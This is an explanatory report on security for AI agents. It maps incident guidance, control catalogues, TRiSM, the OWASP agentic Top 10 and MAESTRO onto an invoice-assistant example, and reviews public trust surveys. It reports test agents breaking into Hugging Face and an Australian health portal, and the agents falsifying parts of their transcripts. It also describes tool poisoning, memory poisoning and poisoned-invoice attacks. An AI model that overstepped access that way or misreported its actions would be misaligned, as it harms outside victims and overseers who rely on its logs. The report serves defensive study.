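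He is right about the intended readers. NIST, NSA and CISA write primarily for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents over long tasks with little supervision. They add that the practices "may also apply to deployers", but give a company such as Hugging Face no steps of its own. His conclusion that the victims "are not covered" goes too far, because the definition of a control incident includes incidents that affect external parties, practice 2 calls for a channel through which affected third parties can report, and practice 8 covers notifying them. The document gives the developer responsibilities to outsiders, but these help outsiders only if the developer detects the incident and acts on it.

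His point about identity is partly right. The National Law Review's summary confirms that identity is missing from the list of monitoring layers, but it appears elsewhere in the practices, since preparation includes managing credentials and the response includes revoking those that agents used. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* also notes a reference to NIST IR 8587, a report on protecting identity tokens, though protecting a token is different from monitoring how an agent uses it. OpenAI's own case supports adding identity to the monitoring layers, because unusual identity-related activity triggered the 19 July alert that led to the discovery that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

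Identity logs are especially useful to a victim because the victim's own systems produce them. Australia's Medicare agency could not inspect an OpenAI agent's reasoning, but a service can record which account opened which page. The two kinds of evidence complement each other. For example, on 20 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face compared the credentials each had found and realised they might be investigating the same incident.

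Until agencies write guidance for them, outside organisations can at least prepare to be notified of a breach. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, suggests asking whether the response plan covers a breach caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to contact, what to request and what the organisation owes its customers. The invoice company could require its payment provider by contract to report a breach within a fixed time, preserve the payment agent's logs and name a contact. It cannot set such terms with a developer whose agent it has never used, so it would depend on its own logs if that agent caused a breach.

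### Planned changes to NIST's guidance

NIST expects to revise its general advice on incidents. NIST Internal Report 8621 sets out the agency's plans and summarises a workshop held on 14 May 2026 with more than 400 participants. At the workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, divided incident management into attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse or malfunction. According to MeriTalk, the planned revision may follow the same division, with Part A covering cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and a possible Part B covering misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

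A hijacked invoice assistant would fall under Part A, and one that used the manager's password unprompted would fall under Part B. The company may not know for days which has happened, so both parts would need the same opening steps. The attack on Hugging Face would fall under both parts, because Hugging Face would follow Part A's advice on intrusions and the developer would follow Part B's advice on unintended actions.

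NIST also plans to examine how its advice on logs should change for AI systems, and to set up a group in which organisations can share lessons from incidents. It has set no deadlines. Investigators want complete records of prompts, outputs and tool use, but those records may contain sensitive information. This problem came up at the workshop and will be hard to solve in any version of the advice. For the invoice company, a log detailed enough to reconstruct every payment would also hold its suppliers' emails, prices and bank details, so the company would have to protect the log as carefully as the ledger.

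## Extending security management frameworks to agents

Protecting a payment log requires someone with the authority to fund the protection and someone to check a year later that it still works. A security management framework organises the work of finding risks, choosing controls, assigning responsibility, checking results and handling incidents. Most frameworks that companies use predate software that chooses its own steps, and several organisations have published additions for agents since 2025. People use the word "framework" for at least four different things, so the invoice company could easily adopt two frameworks that do the same job and leave another job undone.

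### Four kinds of framework

A threat taxonomy names and sorts the things that can go wrong. The NIST draft *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026) sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life cycle at which they occur.

A control catalogue lists safeguards that an organization can choose from. One such catalogue, NIST's Special Publication 800-53 (SP 800-53), contains over 1,000 controls and refinements to them, grouped into 20 families ranging from access control to supply chain risk management.

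A management system sets out how an organisation runs its security, including who is responsible, how it assesses risks and when senior managers review the results. ISO/IEC 27001 is the best-known international standard for such systems, and independent auditors can certify a company against it. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the equivalent standard for managing AI.

A risk framework gives people a common way to decide which risks matter and what to do about them. NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) divides this work into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Its 2024 Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 groups desired outcomes under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover.

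Applied to the fraudster who writes as Harrow Paper, they would contribute different things:

| Kind | Example | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Threat taxonomy | NIST's draft attack taxonomy | A name for the attack and an account of what the fraudster needs |
| Control catalogue | SP 800-53 | Possible safeguards, such as least privilege |
| Management system | ISO/IEC 27001 | An owner for the risk and a date for the next review |
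| Risk framework | AI RMF | A method for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable |

A company needs more than a threat taxonomy, which only organises its concerns, or a control catalogue, which lists many options without a way to rank them. In practice these kinds of document overlap, since ISO/IEC 27001 has an annex of 93 controls and many threat lists suggest mitigations. It still helps to know a document's main purpose before paying someone to implement it.

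### What still holds in the older standards

Much of SP 800-53 applies to agents unchanged. A rule that the assistant's login can't open the payroll works whatever text the model produces. Other controls depend on assumptions about people or conventional programs, and these need additions:

| Control in SP 800-53 | What still holds | What an agent adds |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege (AC-6) | An attacker can't borrow access that the assistant lacks | Limits for each task as well as each login |
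| Separation of duties (AC-5) | Nobody should both request and approve a payment | Two agents with the same model or the same inputs may fail together |
| Input validation (SI-10) | Code should reject malformed data | A well-formed sentence can still mislead, so code must limit what it can influence |
| Configuration change control (CM-3) | Someone approves changes before they take effect | Instructions, tool descriptions, model versions and saved notes all change behaviour |
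| Flaw remediation (SI-2) | The company should install patches promptly | Retraining lowers a failure rate without removing the flaw, so each new version needs testing |
| Penetration testing (CA-8) | Hired attackers find weaknesses that owners miss | One failed attack proves little, so testers must repeat and adapt their attempts |

Separation of duties probably needs the most rethinking. An auditor who checked only for two roles would find two logins and two log entries, and might well approve a pair of agents even though a single email could fool both.

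Change control is hard to apply to the assistant because it assumes that the company makes the changes. Outside developers can change a tool's description or retire a model version, and the assistant saves its own notes. The company can't ask a committee to approve each note, but it can use code to prevent notes based on strangers' emails from influencing payment decisions.

The Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 needs fewer changes because it describes outcomes and leaves the means open. Under Identify, the invoice company's inventory of assets would now have to include the assistant's model version, standing instructions, tools and memory, along with the payment agent, whose workings the company can't see. Respond has to cover a control incident, in which there may be no intruder to expel. Recover has to cover false memories, and if a false note dates from March, last night's backup will contain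 it too. NIST published a preliminary draft of a Cybersecurity Framework profile for AI in December 2025.

ISO/IEC 27001 makes few assumptions about technology, so its requirements for risk owners, internal audits and corrective action apply well to agents. Its certification schedule fits less well, because certification runs in three-year cycles with yearly audits in between, while an agent's behaviour can change whenever somebody connects a tool. The standard does require a new risk assessment when significant changes occur, so a company can solve much of this problem by stating in writing that a new tool or model version counts as significant.

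ISO/IEC 42001 covers topics that a security standard tends to leave out, such as how an AI system could affect people outside the company. An assessment of those effects would include Harrow Paper, which goes unpaid if its money reaches a fraudster. Both certificates attest that a company runs a management process, but neither measures how often its assistant is deceived by a hostile email, so customers can't treat them as proof of that.

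### TRiSM for Agentic AI

TRiSM, short for Trust, Risk and Security Management, combines parts of all four kinds of framework. The analyst firm Gartner introduced the name for AI in general, and Raza and colleagues adapted it to multi-agent systems in a 2025 review. The journal *AI Open* published the peer-reviewed version in 2026. The review describes four pillars, with governance applying to all of them. *Trust, Risk, and Security in Agentic AI*, a shorter survey, counts governance as a fifth pillar.

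| Pillar | Aim | Typical practices | For the invoice company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | People can trace how several agents reached a decision | Logs of messages and reasoning, experiments that remove one input | Finding where an account number came from |
| ModelOps | Changes to models and prompts stay under control | Version records, tests before release, rollback | Retesting the assistant when its model changes |
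| Application security | Outsiders can't hijack or impersonate agents | Authentication, least privilege, sandboxes, prompt filters | Limiting payments in code |
| Model privacy | Private data and shared memory stay protected | Keeping less data, encryption, noise added in training | Keeping one supplier's prices from another |
| Governance | Someone answers for the system and can show what it did | Audit trails, human oversight, legal compliance | Naming the finance manager as the owner |

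Counterfactual analysis looks like the most useful explainability method for this company. Investigators remove or alter one contribution, run the system again and see whether the outcome changes. If the assistant uses the ledger's account number without the suspicious email and a different number with it, the email caused the change. The investigators would have to run each version several times because the model's output varies.

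Raza and colleagues also recommend recording the agents' step-by-step reasoning, and suggest that another model could turn the record into a readable explanation. Both the reasoning and the explanation would then be generated text. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack found that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts, so an explanation might help an investigator decide what to look at but shouldn't be treated as proof of what the agents did.

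The security pillar lists filters for suspicious prompts alongside sandboxes and access controls but doesn't rank them. Adaptive attacks beat most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, so a company has good reason to put the access controls first. The privacy pillar includes homomorphic encryption, which lets a program compute on data without decrypting it. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that this takes a lot of computation, and a company with a few dozen invoices a day would probably protect privacy more by deleting old emails.

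The review sorts the risks of multi-agent systems into four classes:

- Adversarial attacks, in which somebody manipulates an agent and the effects may spread to others.
- Data leakage, in which private information passes between agents, or stays in memory, and reaches someone who shouldn't have it.
- Agent collusion and mode collapse, in which agents reinforce one another's errors or converge on a poor answer.
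- Emergent behaviours, which appear when agents, tools and memory interact and which tests of the separate parts can miss.

"Collusion" is a loose term for the third class, since the review's example is a shared mistake. In ChatDev, a system in which agents play the staff of a software company, an error in a shared planning module led to a faulty design, and the agents approved one another's work because they had no outside standard to test it against.

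The classes also mix causes with effects. In another of the review's cases, a customer-service agent put sarcastic remarks into a feedback store that a second agent used to adjust how the system talked to customers, and the system's replies took on an inappropriate tone. Raza and colleagues call this memory poisoning, a term that usually suggests an attacker, though their account doesn't mention one. When a company decides what to fix, how one agent's text affected another agent's behaviour matters more than what the failure is called.

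### What the TRiSM metrics measure

Raza and colleagues propose two metrics. The Component Synergy Score (CSS) is meant to capture how far agents' actions help one another, and Tool Utilization Efficacy (TUE) whether agents use tools correctly and efficiently. Their 2025 discussion of evaluation defines both in words. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) gives equations for metrics with the same names, but credits them to the Agentic Application Evaluation Framework, so they may not be exactly what Raza and colleagues intended:

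TUE = α × tool selection accuracy + β × tool usage efficiency + γ × API call precision

CSS = (CCUR × WCI) / (1 + CCR)

In the first equation, α, β and γ are weights. Selection accuracy is the rate at which the system picks the most appropriate tool. Efficiency accounts for unnecessary calls and wasted resources. API calls are requests to other programs, and their precision presumably reflects whether the inputs are correct.

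In the second, CCUR is the cross-component utilization rate, or how often one component effectively uses another's output. The score rises with CCUR and the factor WCI, and falls as CCR rises.

Suppose the invoice company compares two assistants on 100 invoices each and sets α at 0.4 and β and γ at 0.3. Both always pick the right tool. The first works quickly, with an efficiency of 0.90, but sends one payment to a fraudster, which lowers its precision to 0.99. The second looks up every account twice, which lowers its efficiency to 0.75, but it misdirects no payments.

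First assistant: TUE = 0.4 × 1.00 + 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.99 = 0.967

Second assistant: TUE = 0.4 × 1.00 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 1.00 = 0.925

The assistant that paid the fraudster gets the higher score. To reverse the order, the weight γ would have to be more than 15 times β, and the evaluators would have to notice that the account was wrong. If they only check that the account number has eight digits, the fraudulent call counts as perfectly precise.

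CSS has a similar weakness. A payment agent that carries out every request from the assistant makes full use of the assistant's output, while one that refuses doubtful requests may lower the rate, unless evaluators count a justified refusal as effective use. The self-copying text that Lee and Tiwari tested could score quite well, since each agent used what the previous one had passed on. Both metrics can help an engineer find a clumsy or wasteful system, but a security test has to include an attacker and count the harm separately.

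The review also offers a score for trustworthiness itself:

T = (C + R + I) / S

Here C is credibility (whether outputs are accurate), R is reliability over time, I is alignment with the user, and S is self-orientation, the degree to which an agent pursues its own goals over the user's. Dividing by S makes the score very sensitive to S when S is small. If all four run from 0 to 1, an agent with 0.9 on the first three and 0.10 on self-orientation scores 27. An agent with the same reliability and alignment, but credibility of only 0.5 and self-orientation of 0.08, scores 28.75. A slight difference in self-orientation, which nobody knows how to measure well, would then outweigh a large difference in accuracy.

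Another formula is a weighted average of trustworthiness, explainability, user-centred performance and coordination. It has no separate term for resistance to attack, although the trustworthiness score can account for violations of safety rules. Raza and colleagues warn that a single number can hide a specific weakness and advise publishing the component scores alongside it, which is sound advice for T too.

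Their paper is a conceptual review, so it doesn't test whether systems built with TRiSM withstand more attacks than systems built without it. They acknowledge that many of the controls have been tried only in laboratories or on narrow tasks. Kearns (2026), in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, starts from the problem that agents often have wider access rights than ordinary users, and reports security gains from TRiSM-guided workflows in healthcare. This is some evidence for the framework, but it comes from one study in one sector. If most of the gain came from cutting those rights, a company could get that part by applying least privilege without adopting TRiSM.

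### Errors in TRiSM's mapping to standards

A company that uses TRiSM mainly to connect its own work with standards that customers or regulators ask about should check each reference first. The review aligns its explainability pillar with an "Explain" function in NIST's AI RMF, but the AI RMF has no such function. NIST describes being explainable and interpretable as one of the characteristics of trustworthy AI, and evaluating it belongs mostly under the Measure function.

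The review also cites ISO/IEC 24029-1 in support of explainability and ModelOps, but that document is about the robustness of neural networks. It groups ISO/IEC 42005 with 42001 as a management system standard, whereas 42005 gives guidance on assessing an AI system's impact.

Raza and colleagues expected the EU's AI Act to apply fully in 2026, as lawmakers then planned. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review.

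These errors don't invalidate the pillars, and the mapping is fairly easy to fix. The company's list of agents, tools and affected people would go under Map, along with each agent's purpose. Attack tests and explanations would go under Measure. Access limits, rollback and shutdown would go under Manage, and naming responsible people would go under Govern. But a compliance officer who copied the original table into an audit file would be claiming conformity with something that doesn't exist.

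### What newer documents on agents add

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit best known for its list of common web vulnerabilities. In December 2025 it released a Top 10 for Agentic Applications. OWASP (2025) credits over 100 contributors, and a review board whose members include representatives of NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The ten entries are:

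1. goal hijacking
2. tool misuse and exploitation
3. identity and privilege abuse
4. supply-chain vulnerabilities
5. unexpected code execution
6. memory and context poisoning
7. insecure communication between agents
8. cascading failures
9. exploitation of people's trust in agents
10. rogue agents.

The list gives people common names for these problems, so an engineer at the invoice company and one at its payment provider can both write "memory and context poisoning" in a contract or test plan and mean roughly the same thing. The last entry covers trouble that an agent causes without an attacker. OWASP also offers a practice application, FinBot, that people can attack to learn the techniques. But ten headings can't describe a particular system, so a company could discuss all of them without finding the route from its own mailbox to its bank account.

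MAESTRO is better suited to finding that route. Ken Huang introduced this threat modelling method through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, in February 2025. Analysts study a system's design to work out how it could fail. They divide the system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem. They look for threats within each layer, then for threats that cross layers.

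The second search is the valuable part because it can find threats that span layers. Suppose a false note about Harrow Paper's bank enters the assistant's memory, which is in the data operations layer. The agent framework retrieves the note, and the payment agent, which is in the ecosystem layer, acts on it. Three reviewers who each checked one layer could all report that their layer works correctly. But the method depends heavily on the analysts, so two teams could draw the same system differently and find different threats.

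NIST's draft attack taxonomy classifies attacks more exactly. It builds on an earlier NIST series on attacks against machine learning, and NIST intends it to inform later standards and practice guides. In its announcement, NIST (2026) describes a focus on agentic systems and a new index of attacks on them, which lets writers of other documents refer to a particular attack precisely. NIST published the taxonomy as an initial public draft on 9 November 2026 and is accepting comments until 18 December. Its terms may still change, so a company that uses it should record which edition it used.

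An attack taxonomy also doesn't cover failures that involve no attacker. If the assistant misreads a corrected invoice and pays twice, there is no attacker with goals and knowledge to classify. To cover such a case, the company would need a risk register or the incident practices that NIST and two other US agencies published in October.

NIST's planned control overlays should be the most useful for choosing safeguards against these threats. An overlay selects controls from a catalogue and adjusts them for one kind of technology. In an August 2025 concept paper, NIST proposed five AI overlays for its SP 800-53 catalogue, including one for single agents and another for multi-agent systems. The invoice company would probably want both, since the single-agent overlay could cover the assistant's tools and the multi-agent one its interactions with the payment agent. Until NIST completes them, the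 company has to select its own controls. For logins and delegation, it can start with NIST's tenets for agent identity.

The overlays are separate from NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), a programme that supports voluntary industry-led guidelines, common protocols, and research on agent identity and security evaluation. The work sometimes called "the NIST standard for agents" is several projects at different stages, so a supplier that claims to comply with it should be able to name the document and version.

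Five countries also issued joint guidance on agents in April 2026. For a company that trades across their borders, its main advantage may be that there is one agreed text to read instead of five national ones to compare. Such guidance is only advice, so following it doesn't replace contracts, legal duties or testing.

Agreement among these documents is weaker evidence than it appears, because some of the same people worked on several of them. Huang, who introduced MAESTRO, also contributed to OWASP's list. Vassilev co-authored NIST's taxonomy and praised the OWASP list in its press release. Such overlap is proper and hard to avoid in a small field, but it means that three documents listing the same risk may reflect one circle of experts rather than three separate investigations.

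### A risk register for the invoice assistant

A risk register lists risks, with an owner and a plan for each. The two entries below are for the invoice company. They assume that the assistant may request up to £5,000 at a time and can't edit bank details in the ledger, and that the payment agent may move up to £50,000 a day.

| | Tool-use risk | Agent-to-agent risk |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Money in the company's bank account | The same money, and a correct record of payments |
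| Trust boundary | Between the outside developer's currency converter and the assistant | Between the payment provider's agent and the assistant |
| Threat | A changed tool description makes the assistant put a fraudster's account number in payment requests | The payment agent reports that a completed transfer failed, and the assistant requests it again |
| Existing control | The £5,000 limit, and no power to edit bank details | Authentication of both agents, and an evening summary for staff |
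| Needed extension | The payment tool accepts only an order number, and code looks up the account; the software stops if a description changes | Authority to pay each order works once; code checks the bank's record before any retry |
| Responsible party | The finance manager owns the risk; the assistant's engineer maintains the code | The finance manager owns the risk; the provider must keep logs and report faults under its contract |
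| Test | Connect a poisoned converter to a test copy; no request may name an account outside the ledger | Have a test payment agent report failure after paying, or stop responding; no order may be paid twice |
| Trigger for review | A new tool, a changed description or a new model version | Two requests for one order, or a change to the provider's agent or subcontractors |

Different frameworks supply different rows of the table. OWASP's list or NIST's taxonomy can suggest the threats, MAESTRO can help find the trust boundaries, and SP 800-53 supplies candidate controls. The practice of naming an owner and a trigger for review comes from management systems. A risk framework helps decide how much effort each risk deserves, which the table does not cover.

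Many companies make that decision by multiplying the likelihood of an attack by its cost. The cost is fairly easy to estimate here, but the likelihood is close to a guess because it depends on whether a capable attacker takes an interest. The largest possible loss is a firmer basis for the decision. Ten fraudulent requests of £5,000 would reach the payment agent's daily limit of £50,000 before anyone read the evening summary. Capping the assistant's requests at £20,000 a day would reduce the largest possible daily loss by 60%, however likely an attack is.

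In the first entry, code decides which account receives the money, so engineers can test it with a manageable number of cases, such as an unknown order, an order already paid, and a supplier with two accounts. Measuring how often the model follows a poisoned description takes many more trials. No failures in 300 independent trials would suggest, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1% for descriptions like those tested (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), but a new attacker may write something quite unlike them. The company should therefore require the code to pass its test before the system goes live, and treat the model's failure rate as useful background.

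In the second entry, the company can't freely test the provider's real agent, since it runs on somebody else's computers and moves real money. A stand-in that sends false reports shows how the company's own side reacts, but not how often the real agent would send one, so the contract has to cover logs and fault reporting. The finance manager still owns the risk, because even if the contract lets the company recover its money, Harrow Paper will expect an explanation from the company, not the provider.

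Both extensions can delay legitimate payments. A transfer may take a while to appear in the bank's record, so checking before a retry could leave an honest supplier waiting until the next day. Stopping the assistant whenever a description changes will sometimes halt all payments because a developer corrected a spelling mistake. The manager might accept the first delay and limit the second by disconnecting only the converter instead of stopping the assistant, since most suppliers bill in pounds and could still be paid.

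Some risk remains after the changes. A converter that returned false exchange rates would pass the first test, so it needs its own entry, perhaps with a check against a published rate.

### Whether frameworks improve security

Critics of security standards often object that companies collect certificates and remain insecure. The objection is partly valid for agents, because the case for the new frameworks rests more on expert agreement than on measured results. OWASP's press release contains many endorsements, several from companies that sell protection for agents, but no figures on incidents prevented. Raza and colleagues concede that many organisations lack the skills or structures for TRiSM, which can make its adoption superficial.

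Publicly describing a risk also doesn't ensure that anyone will control it. More than a year after Invariant Labs described tool poisoning, none of the set-ups that Shaikh and Montaruli tested checked tool descriptions for it, and several maintainers considered such checks someone else's job. More lists of threats probably wouldn't change that, but clearly assigning responsibility might.

Written procedures can matter a good deal. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff had no written rule for when to stop the test run, and such a rule might have ended it two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

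Conventional security offers somewhat better evidence. Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme that certifies organisations against five basic technical controls, such as installing updates and restricting user access. The UK government reports that organisations with these controls make 92% fewer claims on cyber insurance. But careful organisations are more likely to seek the certificate, so the controls can't account for the whole difference. The scheme is also much closer to a short checklist of technical measures than to a broad framework like TRiSM, so its record is only weak evidence of whether such a framework would work.

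Paperwork also takes time away from testing. If a finance manager has two hours a month for the assistant, running the two tests above would almost certainly do more good than completing a register of 80 risks. One way to check whether an entry in the register is useful is to imagine deleting it. The entry protects nothing if deleting it wouldn't change what the assistant can do, what anyone tests or who gets a phone call. Deleting "Staff will remain alert to AI fraud" would change none of these, but deleting "The payment tool accepts only an order number" would let the model choose an account again.

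NIST's standards initiative includes work on security evaluations that would let customers compare agents. If the results were published, the invoice company could learn more about a supplier from them than from a statement of compliance. Insurers could also provide evidence, since they learn which controls a company had and which losses it later claimed for. For that evidence to be useful here, they would have to record losses caused by agents separately from other computer fraud, and note whether the agent's limits were set in code or only in its instructions.

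## Public trust in agent systems

A large customer or an insurer can ask a company how it limits its agents. The owner of Harrow Paper has less leverage and may not know that an agent reads her invoices. Whether she can trust the arrangement depends partly on what "trust" means, and security engineers use the word in a sense most people would find odd.

### Trust, reliance and trusted components

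People rely on something when they plan as though it will work, even if they doubt that it will. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, most philosophers treat trust as reliance plus some further element, but they disagree about what it is. Annette Baier pointed to how people react to failure. They are disappointed when an alarm clock breaks, but feel betrayed when a friend breaks a promise. Trustworthiness, unlike trust, is a property of the party that people depend on, which must at least be competent and willing to do what they expect. The public can therefore trust a company that is careless or distrust one that is careful.

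In security engineering, a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy, whether or not the component is reliable. If ordinary code looks up each supplier's account number in a ledger before a payment, the code and the ledger are both trusted components, because an error in either could send money to the wrong account. Engineers generally want as few such components as possible. A company that stops the model from filling in account numbers makes the model less trusted in this sense, and probably makes the whole system more trustworthy.

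Katherine Hawley's account of trust suits companies well because it doesn't require anyone to know a company's motives. She holds that trusting people to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and that they will. Distrusting them means believing that they have the commitment but not relying on them to meet it. A commitment can be implicit or come with a role, and it need not be to the person who trusts.

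Suppose a clerk's employer has closed every route for paying suppliers except the assistant. The clerk uses it daily but doesn't believe that its developer will keep its promises about security, so she relies on a developer she distrusts. The encyclopedia entry allows for this and adds that people forced to rely on those they distrust try to keep them at a safe distance. The clerk might, for instance, keep her own list of payments. It is doubtful that software can have commitments to keep, but her employer and the developer can, so "trust in an agent" makes most sense as reliance on the software combined with trust in the people who answer for it.

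Suppose an agent in a developer's test breaks into a government portal that holds a patient's records, much as OpenAI's agents breached an Australian one. The patient had never heard of the test, so she neither trusted nor distrusted the developer. On Hawley's account, she can still call the developer untrustworthy if it had an implicit commitment to keep its agents out of other people's systems. The account is weaker on whether anyone could reasonably have counted on that commitment beforehand, a criticism the entry makes of implicit commitments in general. The engineering sense of trust helps here. The developer's sandbox had in effect become a trusted component, because the patient's privacy depended on it, though nobody at the agency had chosen it or could check it.

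### Why agent security concerns the public

The patient's case suggests a more general argument:

1. People who don't use agents bear some of the risk from them.
2. These people can't inspect the systems.
3. They must therefore judge by institutions, disclosures and audits.
4. If those signals are weak or late, their trust is poorly grounded.

Therefore, the public has a legitimate interest in how securely companies run agents, and in what they disclose.

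The 2026 incidents support the first premise, since neither Hugging Face nor the Australian agency was using the agents that broke in. NIST also asked industry how to manage agents' interactions with people who aren't using them directly, and warned that unchecked risks could affect public safety. But an agent that sorts a company's own files, with no network access and nobody else's data, mostly endangers its owner. The argument therefore applies only to agents that hold other people's information or money, or can reach other people's systems.

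Outsiders can inspect some parts of agent systems. Anyone can read the code of an open-source agent, researchers can rent the same models, and a victim can examine its own logs. But outsiders can't see the instructions, permissions and connected tools that a particular company has given its agent. Even with access, most people wouldn't be able to judge an agent. In a US survey of 5,154 adults, conducted from 5 July to 1 August 2026, respondents judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. They averaged 48% correct, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. Daily users averaged 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics.

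The third premise doesn't account for a regular supplier's long experience, though experience is a poor guide to rare failures. If an assistant mishandles 1% of invoices, independently of one another, a supplier still has about a 60% chance of seeing 50 correct payments in a row (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). The patient with records in the portal has no such experience.

The fourth premise runs together two things that philosophers separate. Trust is justified if it rests on good evidence, and well-grounded if the trusted party really is trustworthy. Someone who trusted a developer in the months between a breach and its disclosure may have had good evidence and still been wrong. Slow disclosure also weakens later evidence, because silence stops being reassuring. Suppose one developer in ten has had a serious incident this quarter, and those that have had one disclose it promptly with probability *d*.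 If a developer has disclosed nothing, the chance that it has had an incident is

0.1 × (1 − d) / (0.1 × (1 − d) + 0.9).

With *d* at 0.9, this is about 1%. With *d* at 0.2, it is about 8%, only slightly below the 10% an outsider would have assumed without any news. So a record of prompt disclosure is valuable even in quarters with nothing to disclose.

More people are using AI, but this doesn't necessarily mean they trust it. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of US adults who never use AI in everyday life fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% that November, while the share who use it daily rose from 14% to 21%. These figures cover AI in general rather than agents specifically, and they measure reliance rather than trust. A clerk with no other way to pay suppliers would count as a daily user even without trusting the system. People who use AI are more willing to delegate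 to it, but the surveys can't establish whether use increases trust or trust increases use.

A better reply is to accept the argument and conclude that the public should distrust agents. That may well be right about particular companies. But distrust also has drawbacks, since a supplier who refused to deal with any assistant might turn away one that catches false bank details more reliably than a tired clerk. A lack of evidence doesn't require distrust either, because people can withhold judgement.

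In *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, NIST says it aims to foster standards that "build public trust in AI agents". That is a good aim if the standards make agents safer and people notice, but standards that only make people feel safer would leave the public more exposed than before. Baier proposed a test that distinguishes these cases fairly well, which is whether the trust would survive if people knew what the other party was relying on to keep it. A developer that relies on victims not hearing about breaches would fail this test.

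### What surveys show about agents

Most surveys ask about "AI", which few people take to mean agents. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans in February 2026 what type of AI first came to mind, 29% named chatbots and fewer than 1% named agents.

A few surveys come closer to measuring public trust in agents. In December 2025, YouGov asked Americans how far they trusted AI systems to "go beyond providing information and make decisions and/or take actions". It also asked which tasks they would never trust AI to do. A later survey, reported in YouGov's *One in five American adults under 30 say they have had an ongoing personal friendship with an AI chatbot*, asked about tasks that AI might do without human review or oversight. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked whether people worried more about autonomous agents or human misuse of AI.

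| Survey | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 8 December 2025 | 1,187 US adults | 18% trusted AI to decide or act; 53% did not |
| YouGov, 4 December 2025 | 1,287 US adults | 68% would never trust AI to act for them without reviewing each action |
| YouGov, 26–29 June 2026 | 1,126 US adult citizens | 28% would definitely or probably let AI negotiate a major purchase; 28% would let it answer their calls and messages |
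| Quinnipiac University Poll, released 30 September 2026 | US adults | 33% worried more about autonomous agents harming humanity, 52% about people using AI to harm it |

The 18% and 28% figures come from different questions, so they don't show that trust grew. People may find it easier to accept an AI that haggles over a car than one that "takes actions" in general. In the June survey, 52% of people who used AI at least daily would let it negotiate for them, compared with 8% of those who never used it. The Quinnipiac question doesn't measure trust in agents either, because someone who feared both dangers equally had to pick one or decline to answer.

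The four results above come from one country. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports a survey across several regions in which about eight in ten respondents preferred systems that ask before acting in high-stakes settings, such as handling money, even if that made the systems slower. The survey measured stated preferences, so it doesn't show how people would act after many approval requests, when consent fatigue may have set in.

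None of these surveys asked the same question about agents before and after the incidents that became public in July 2026. The closest comparisons concern AI in general:

- Quinnipiac found 53% of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March.
- A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 US adults, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, found 39% seeing a negative effect on society in September, up from 36% in August. A three-point change is within the sampling error for two polls of about that size, and by August the news was already out.
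- Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) records a fall in trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026. A yearly comparison can't isolate the events of one month.

Even a clear drop in trust would be hard to attribute to any one event. Between July and September, Americans also heard a resigning researcher warn of human extinction and company leaders call for a slowdown. The survey Rutgers reported might partly answer this, because its fieldwork began before OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July and ended after it. Researchers could compare people who answered before and after that date, provided the two groups were otherwise alike.

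The Hungarian news site 444's *Nálunk is nőtt az AI miatt aggódók aránya* (2026) describes a Pew survey of more than 42,000 people in 37 countries, conducted between February and mid-May. In the median country, 37% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 41% felt both equally. The survey covered AI in general rather than agent systems, but it gives later work an international baseline.

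Whatever the cause, later polls show that Americans are concerned about AI security. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. In the same poll, 57% called AI bad for society, but 49% called it bad for them personally. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten US adults consider it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. Both polls asked about AI in general.

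### How people come to overtrust agents

People who tell pollsters they distrust AI may still accept its output without checking it. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that only 34% of daily users always check AI's answers. Skipping a check isn't necessarily a mistake, since some answers, such as recipes, don't need one. Overtrust means relying on a system more than its performance justifies, and it matters most where errors are rare but serious.

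OWASP's list of agent risks includes human-agent trust exploitation, in which attackers use people's over-trust in an agent to manipulate them, according to TechRepublic's summary. SecureFlag, a security training company, gives an example in which an attacker gets a poisoned invoice into a system where a finance assistant reads invoices and recommends payments. The assistant confidently recommends a payment, and a person approves it. In the log, this looks like an ordinary human approval, so the agent's part is hard to detect and the reviewer may take the blame.

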